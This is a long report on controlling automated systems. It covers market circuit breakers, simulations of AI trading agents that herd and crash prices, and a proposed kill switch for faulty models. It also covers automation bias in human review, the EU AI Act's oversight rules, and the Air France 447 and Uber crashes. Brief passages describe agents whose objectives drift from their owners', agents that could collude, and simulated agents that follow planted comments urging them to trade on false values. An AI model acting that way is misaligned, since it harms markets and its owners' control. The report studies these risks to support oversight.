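On 24 August 2015 US shares opened sharply lower, and the single-share rule produced 1,278 pauses in 471 securities. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's but represent a basket of investments. A pause in one security can damage the pricing of another, because dealers price a fund from its holdings. With some of those holdings paused or not yet open, many dealers withdrew. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell about 26% at its low, while the index fell about 5%. Some securities reopened at prices that were too low and then hit the upper band as they recovered.

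China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On the rule's first day, 4 January, the market hit the 7% limit within minutes of reopening after the halt. On 7 January, it hit the limit about two minutes after reopening, and trading lasted roughly a quarter of an hour in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

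The thresholds were probably too close together. Anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that another 2% fall would stop them from selling until the next day. Something similar had happened in New York on 27 October 1997, when trading halted at falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. After the first halt, the index took 24 minutes to reach the second limit, and trading ended early with the market down only about 7%.

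The present US rule halts trading when the market falls 7% and again at 13%, a gap of six percentage points. Trading stopped at the 7% level on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and the market never reached 13%. It closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, so the halts didn't always end the selling. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no rush to sell before them. However, the group's members run or use the system it was judging, and four halts are a small sample.

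Economists call such a rush the magnet effect. In a model by Subrahmanyam (1994), traders who fear a halt sell earlier, which makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) also finds that a market becomes more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold as it gets close. Field evidence is mixed, because prices that approach a threshold are usually falling for other reasons too. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied pauses in single US shares and found that the pauses helped traders settle on a price but left trading more volatile and more expensive afterwards.

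### The Bank of England's concern about AI agents

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, though herding could pose one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). MPs later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden replied that it was testing whether AI agents might herd and amplify a sell-off (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

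In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond alike to the same prompts or triggers, they could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives have drifted from the ones their owners set. She did not propose a rule, but raised as a question for research whether markets need a safeguard, comparable to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that could restrict or halt all trading when faulty AI models cause a crash.

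The Bank is working on simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an artificial market in which language models and managers that follow fixed rules run portfolios, so that researchers can study what makes decisions more or less correlated. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had no results to report.

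The Bank's warnings have since become stronger. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The committee's assessment that month also examined agents at different institutions responding to similar information, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

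### Whether AI traders herd in simulations

Unrelated mistakes by many traders mostly cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how far this holds for language models. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value could explain. If what remains has variance σ² for each model and an average correlation of ρ, the average of N such decisions has variance:

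(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so ρ was nearly a half. Averaging ten models lowers the variance to about 0.011, and averaging a thousand barely lowers it further. Models with higher scores on general tests also behaved more alike, although the 21 pairs in that comparison came from only seven models.

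When the information was good, acting alike did no harm in a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues. Replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to the true value. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tested whether they follow instructions. Each condition had only three runs.

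Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 paper in the European Central Bank's working paper series that does not represent the bank's views, studied a run on an investment fund. Thirty of its 50 investors are AI agents that must decide whether to redeem. Redeeming pays 1, and staying pays:

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1, and W is the number of other investors who redeem. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling assets in a hurry. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems but about 0.79 if the other 29 agents do, so a run can justify itself. Below 0.5 everyone should redeem, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay.

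The researchers compared Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, with the language model DeepSeek R1. The Q-learning agents trained over 500,000 rounds. When the fund could default and pay nothing, they learned to redeem together even in strong conditions where staying paid more on average. Each default lowered their estimate of what staying was worth, and once they stopped staying they had little chance to correct it. The language model calculated the average payoff and avoided this mistake. But when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, identical copies with the same instructions made different predictions about one another, and only some redeemed. Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of θ made their reasoning more alike, because they all then followed a cutoff rule.

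These copies disagreed where theory supports either choice. Breeden is concerned about news that points clearly one way. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this directly in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*. They recorded how three language models traded 300 shares in various conditions, then filled a simulated market with up to 800 agents that made the same choices. After a fake headline about an accounting investigation, two models sold every time and the third sold 77% of the time. The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model.

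| Shock | No agents | Agents, no controls | Agents, with exchange price bands | Agents, with a freeze on their orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| A crash like that of 2010 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 12.9% | 9.2% |

Together the agents owned 120,000 shares, as many as the seller in the second row. They did far more damage after the headline because they sold within about four minutes instead of ten. Their selling was still gradual enough for the five-minute average to fall along with the price, so the price bands never triggered a pause in the headline runs. The freeze in the last column blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall.

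Wang and Saxena also tried stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a loss reaches 3%. In 400 of 450 shocks the price fell by more than half, as each wave of sales set off the next. This is the same feedback as in 1987, and it suggests that a loss limit for a trading agent should stop the agent without selling its shares.

The size of these crashes depends on an invented and fairly thin market in which every agent owns the same share and sells all of it at once. When each agent instead decided on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, although 600 did so in 97%. Shown two real hoaxes from 2013 and 2023, GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the report needed confirmation, while the other two models nearly always sold.

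### What a switch for faulty models would need

A price-based halt needs only an index level and a clock. A switch that stops faulty models would also have to identify their orders. EU rules already make firms record which algorithm was behind an order, but firms use their own codes, so the records would not show if fifty firms were renting the same language model. In the US, firms report orders to a central audit trail by the next morning, which helps investigators but is too late to use during a crash. Each order would therefore have to arrive with a label naming the model and its version, and someone would have to check that firms label their orders honestly.

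Even an accurate label might not identify the fault, because instructions change how a model trades. With one standard prompt, Luna agents in Wang and Saxena's market did not sell in response to falling prices. When the researchers divided the same agents among five investor personalities, including a trend-follower, 400 of them deepened the 2010-style crash from 9.2% to 12.7%. A switch that halted a model would stop its cautious users as well as the trend-followers.

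Deciding that a model is faulty is even harder, since sound models also sell together when the news is bad. One way to avoid having to diagnose the model during a crash is to let a sharp price fall trigger the switch and apply it only to AI agents, as in the simulated freeze. The freeze did little harm after true bad news, because other investors moved the price to its new level. But it also triggered in calm conditions for the two models that traded then, between 0.6 and 2.4 times an hour depending on the model. Over a trading day of six and a half hours, that is roughly 4 to 16 false halts in a single share.

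Stopping the agents could also remove buyers. Suppose a market receives sell orders for 100 shares a second and buy orders for 90, with agents placing 30 of the sells and 40 of the buys. Without the agents, there are 70 sells and 50 buys, so the shortage of buy orders doubles from 10 to 20 shares a second. Before using the switch, an exchange would need to know whether the agents were buying more than they were selling. The simulated agents mostly sold in a crash, but real ones may also act as dealers, and the 2010 crash got worse when automated dealers left.

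A graduated response would reduce this danger. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for networks of AI agents that respond to signals besides price, such as a jump in how often agents transact with one another. They would first slow particular agents or raise their costs, and would pause everything only as a last resort. Brokers are well placed to apply the early steps, because they know which accounts agents operate and can already block orders. Robinhood, a US broker for small investors, reported more than 150,000 agent-operated accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. An exchange or regulator would still have to coordinate the brokers, because no broker can see the others' agents.

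Restarting is simple after a price-based halt, which ends after a set time. If agents stopped by the switch also restart on a timer, with the same model and the same false headline, they may finish the sale they had begun. Someone has to find out what went wrong before they restart. Meanwhile, the agents' owners need another way to trade, or they won't be able to sell their shares in a falling market.

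## Human review of individual decisions

A trading halt comes after many decisions have gone wrong together. In slower work, such as lending or hiring, a firm can have a person approve or correct each decision before it takes effect. This reduces losses only if the person notices the wrong decisions. In experiments, people reviewing a system's output have missed about a fifth to four-fifths of its errors, depending on the task and the kind of error.

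### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether a computer aid makes people less vigilant. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, each student had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

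| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 where the aid was silent | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 where the aid was wrong | 3.92 wrong instructions followed (65%) | No instructions to follow |
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

Only one student with the aid ignored all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one. On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. People who underrate an aid but still follow it probably do so to save effort.

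According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students did better, but this is true only of the twelve events where the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the other 88 events and about 6 fewer on those twelve. The aid would therefore do more harm than good if an error on one of the twelve were more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary error.

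Professional pilots also followed false warnings. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator with a modern cockpit (*Automation bias*, 1998). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down an engine when the warning display showed a fire that no other instrument confirmed, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire to look for. The pilots said afterwards that it would be safer not to shut down an engine without other signs, which suggests they were not simply being cautious. Some also remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

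Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Alberdi (2009) argues that training and new procedures are popular remedies but address only some of the causes. In a 2017 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera also found the bias among people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace, although researchers had often attributed it to juggling several tasks. A firm therefore can't assume that giving reviewers only one task will protect them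 from it.

### When errors are rare

The students saw a faulty output about once in eight events. A reviewer of a good system may see one in a hundred or fewer, and people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

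Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that this effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses came from pressing "no" too quickly out of habit. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same pattern among radiologists, who were not racing through images. The researchers slipped mammograms with known results into a hospital's normal workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In a laboratory session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

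A more accurate system can still be safer overall. On Wolfe and colleagues' figures, searchers would miss 16 of 100 tools spread across 1,000 images, but only three if there were ten tools, even though the share missed nearly doubles. The earlier lender example, in which a better model left the loss unchanged, assumed a much steeper fall in the catch rate. Judging a loan is very different from looking for a hammer in a suitcase, so a firm can only tell which case it is in by measuring its own reviewers' catch rate.

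### Recent experiments on checking AI output

In the recent experiment closest to finance, 2,784 crowdworkers checked figures from company reports. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed each worker ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each alongside a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong.

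| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as one with two digits swapped | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules on which emissions to count | 31% |

The crowdworkers were fairly good at noticing when a number didn't match the table, but poor at noticing when a number from the table was the wrong one to use, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. They also had trouble recognising when an unusual figure was correct. For one table, only 21% accepted the proposed figure, which was correct for a technical reason.

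Beck and colleagues also randomly varied the conditions. People who had to supply the right figure after rejecting one rejected slightly fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference either, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but the researchers could not assign scepticism at random, so another trait of the sceptics may explain this.

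Experts might resist automation bias better than crowdworkers, who have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it.

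Experienced reviewers do better than inexperienced ones when an AI's suggestion is wrong, but they still make many errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller gap between tutors and crowdworkers in decisions about tutoring. When an AI suggested a wrong label without explaining it, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and crowdworkers 76%.

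AI advice can also raise average accuracy without helping people catch the AI's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. A firm that measured only overall accuracy would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch the AI's errors.

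These experiments are also simpler than much real review work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial checking tasks or on theory without data. A developer overseeing an AI agent has to follow a long series of actions, which is harder than judging one figure in a table.

### Whether people and AI decide better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they did worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. That loss was 0.27 in tasks that required choosing between options, which is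 what most reviewers do.

Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better at the task alone, but when the person was better alone, the combination outperformed both by 0.46.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

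Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no good way to decide when the AI was wrong.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later reviewed 420 papers on generative AI and found similar results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need more checking than usual.

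Under both analyses, human review can still be justified even when the system is better on average. Most of the experiments count every error equally, while a firm may care mainly about a few disastrous ones. A reviewer who wrongly reverses four small decisions but stops one ruinous payment lowers the accuracy rate but saves the firm money. This works only if the reviewer is good at recognising ruinous cases in particular.

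### Rejecting good decisions

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a system that is right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the algorithm perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

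Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied the effect of managers' overrides on hiring at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and new hires then stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one, but those who did this more often hired workers who left sooner, given similar applicants. The managers may have wanted qualities other than a likelihood of staying, but the researchers found no sign that these hires were more productive.

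Some people do override algorithms well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in the courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk assessment 70% of the time. It also cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which about a tenth of the judges outperformed the algorithm and the rest did worse when they overrode it. A firm therefore needs to know which reviewers' overrides turn out well.

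Under-reliance on AI advice can be a larger problem than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. They failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. But when a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team missed 64.5% of its chances to adopt a correct answer. A second AI reviewer could likewise make a human reviewer more likely to miss a correct answer, by confirming a wrong one he already believed.

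### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the supervision these policies require, and that the policies also do harm by making it easier for agencies to use algorithms they should have rejected. An agency can adopt a faulty or unjust algorithm, cite the human reviewer as proof that it is safe, and blame the reviewer when it fails.

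Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before the public or its representatives approve a system, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that its proposed form of oversight would work.

One reply is that oversight fails mainly because organisations design it badly. Sterz and colleagues (2024) say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. If someone who lacks one of these fails, that is weak evidence that oversight cannot work. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that people in such systems serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as explaining a decision to the person it affects or taking responsibility for it. A reviewer who catches few errors could still be useful for these. Crootof and colleagues also want the law to regulate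 the person and the machine as one system, so they share Green's objection to simply adding a human.

The replies weaken Green's first claim more than his second. Review can be effective under the right conditions, but an agency that has not tested its reviewers does not know whether it has created those conditions, and it can still use the reviewers as an excuse. His demand for evidence is also appropriate for private firms. A bank that says a person checks every loan should be able to state what share of wrong decisions that person catches.

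### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

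The experiments give little reason to expect awareness to help much. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and the pilots could explain afterwards why a single fire warning was not enough. Laux and Ruschemeier also object to how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must make awareness possible, but the bias occurs among the staff of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and sets the workload and incentives. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't mention automation bias.

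Enforcement will also be difficult because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, a regulator can't prove that a reviewer deferred too much without knowing what the right decision would have been, and often nobody knows. Errors that a firm plants would avoid this problem because their right answers are known in advance.

The high-risk list includes systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness or set a credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud. It therefore covers a bank's model for personal loans but not one that assesses only companies. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the change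 to 27 July 2026.

EU data protection law restricts credit decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender may therefore still fall under the rule even if an employee clicks "approve". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated if their staff rely heavily on a system's recommendation.

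### Designing the review

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the system's output stops them from copying it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this along with two other ways to make people think before accepting advice. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation at once, but people liked them less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people from the US Military Academy and the general public gave an initial answer before seeing an AI's suggestion. They switched to a wrong suggestion in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other.

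Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the system's answer may simply make them more stubborn. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The method also takes as long as making the decision from scratch. It therefore suits cases where an error would have the worst consequences, plus a random sample of the rest.

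Showing reviewers evidence for and against a decision works less reliably than it sounds. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its answer even when it was wrong. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations or confidence levels. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from an AI that provided explanations, but that comparison can't establish that the explanations were the cause. Jovchevski and colleagues propose two kinds of help that work against the recommendation: "reflection machines", which ask the user questions about a decision, and "defeaters", which give reasons to doubt the output. Their argument is mainly philosophical, and both ideas need testing on real reviewers. Meanwhile, a lender can show the applicant's payslip next to the income figure the model used, so that the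 reviewer has something to check besides the model's explanation.

A cap on caseload gives reviewers time to check each decision properly. Suppose four reviewers each have 140 hours a month and must together review 10,000 decisions, which leaves 3.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can do only 3,360, so requiring them to approve all 10,000 means that most checks will be superficial. The senior sign-off that Amazon reportedly introduced for AI-assisted code would also be limited by reviewers' time.

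There is little evidence for any particular cap on the number of cases per reviewer. In Beck and colleagues' main analysis, people who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, and the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. The researchers did not control how long people took. A firm can run a better test by giving randomly chosen reviewers fewer cases and comparing their catch rates with those of the other reviewers.

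Reviewers also need the authority to reject a system's output. The EDPS warns that they may hold back for fear of the consequences if the system is right. It gives the example of the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests dividing authority between several levels. In its example of a system for assessing job applicants, the person handling a case can ignore the AI's evaluation, and others who watch for wider patterns can switch the evaluation off.

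The support for this comes from cases and common sense rather than controlled trials. Authority to intervene isn't enough by itself. Citigroup's trader could have cancelled the mistaken basket but dismissed the warnings. Hoffman, Kahn and Li's results are a reason to record every override and compare its outcome with the system's recommendation. In lending, a bank can do this only when the reviewer approved a loan against the model's advice, because a refused loan has no outcome to observe.

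### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A firm can test its reviewers the same way, by mixing decisions it knows to be wrong into their normal work and counting how many they reject. This may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching for rare targets missed fewer of them after short bursts in which targets were common and they got feedback on their answers.

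Suppose a lender's system makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of them wrong, and each uncaught error costs $5,000. All the figures are illustrative.

| | 30% catch rate | 80% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by reviewers | 30 | 80 |
| Missed | 70 | 20 |
| Loss from missed errors | $350,000 | $100,000 |

The higher catch rate is worth $250,000, but wrongly rejecting too many correct decisions can cancel that gain. Suppose the reviewers with the 30% catch rate wrongly reject 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, or 99, and those with the 80% rate wrongly reject 5%, or 495. If each of the 396 additional wrong rejections costs more than about $630 in lost business, the reviewers who catch more errors leave the lender worse off. The lender should therefore measure both the catch rate and the wrong-rejection rate.

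The number of planted errors it needs depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance d either side of a catch rate p, the approximate number is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If reviewers catch about 50% of errors, the lender needs about 96 known errors (3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01) to estimate that rate with a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. A 5-point margin takes four times as many, about 384. If the lender plants no errors, it would have to recheck about 9,600 decisions to find 96 natural ones, assuming a 1% error rate.

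Those 96 errors measure the whole team. If eight reviewers see 12 each, the margin of error for each reviewer is about 28 percentage points, which is too wide to justify rewarding or dismissing anyone. The lender could combine several months' results to narrow it, if the work and the system haven't changed much.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose half of them are swapped digits and half are figures that break a rule, and reviewers catch 82% of the first kind and 31% of the second, as Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers did. The measured catch rate will be about 57%. If four-fifths of the system's real errors are of the second kind, the catch rate for real errors is about 41%. The lender should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of error and weight the rates by how often each kind occurs in practice.

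Tests of AI reviewers suggest kinds of errors to plant when testing human reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used financial briefs with swapped digits and figures from the wrong period or company. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had removed information instead of changing it. A lender that only alters figures in its test files won't find out whether its reviewers notice a missing bank statement.

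Adding 96 errors to 10,000 decisions also raises the share that are wrong from 1% to 1.9%. If reviewers catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, the measured catch rate will be somewhat higher than it would be without the planted errors, so the lender can't rely on it after the planting stops. The lender should also spread the planted cases over the month, because reviewers who recognise a test will be more careful until it ends.

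An error planted to test reviewers must never take effect. The software should block the case whatever the reviewer decides, and the firm should test that block before it starts planting errors. Otherwise, the firm could issue a real loan because a reviewer missed a planted error.

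## Taking over from the system in an emergency

A reviewer may have ten minutes to judge a payment or a loan, but the person in charge of an aircraft or a car may have a few seconds to respond when its automated system fails. In that time they must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, act, and see whether the action is working. A delay in any step leaves less time for the others. In 2009, the pilots of Air France flight 447 noticed the failure at once but misunderstood it. In 2018, the operator of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, did not look up until about a second before the car hit a pedestrian.

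### Air France 447

Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet on the night of 1 June 2009. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings became incorrect, and the autopilot disconnected.

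The pilots had to start flying by hand just as they lost the aircraft's protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Under the A330's "normal law", computers limit this angle, called the angle of attack, so that the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers reject the speed readings, they switch to "alternate law", which removes the limit and leaves only a stall warning.

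The pilots noticed the autopilot's alarm immediately. Eleven seconds later, the monitoring co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds and noted the change to alternate law. But no message identified unreliable airspeed as the cause, and one gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Neither pilot called for Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to switch off the automatic guidance and set a known nose angle and engine thrust. Those settings don't depend on the airspeed probes.

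The pilot at the controls had meanwhile raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The stall warning had sounded briefly within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, and it came on again 46 seconds after the disconnection and persisted. The pilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The three speed readings agreed again about a minute after the first failure, so the original fault was over before the aircraft began to fall from its peak of about 38,000 feet.

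The stall warning then made it harder for the crew to see the effect of their actions. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds and stopped just as the captain returned, although the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Below 60 knots, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning, because slow air can't move the sensors reliably. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

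The BEA compared 17 similar events and found that those crews also had difficulty analysing the situation, rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and often thought the stall warning made no sense, but none of them crashed. The pilot's long nose-up input is harder to explain, and the BEA offers several possible reasons. For example, he may have feared flying too fast, or followed the guidance bars on his display, which had reappeared and at times indicated that he should climb.

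### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a modified Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

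| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
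| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; suppressed action for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking into the car's path.

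Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard while the operator was supposed to take over, but it gave her no alert. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limit, it would slow only gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

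The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last downward glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

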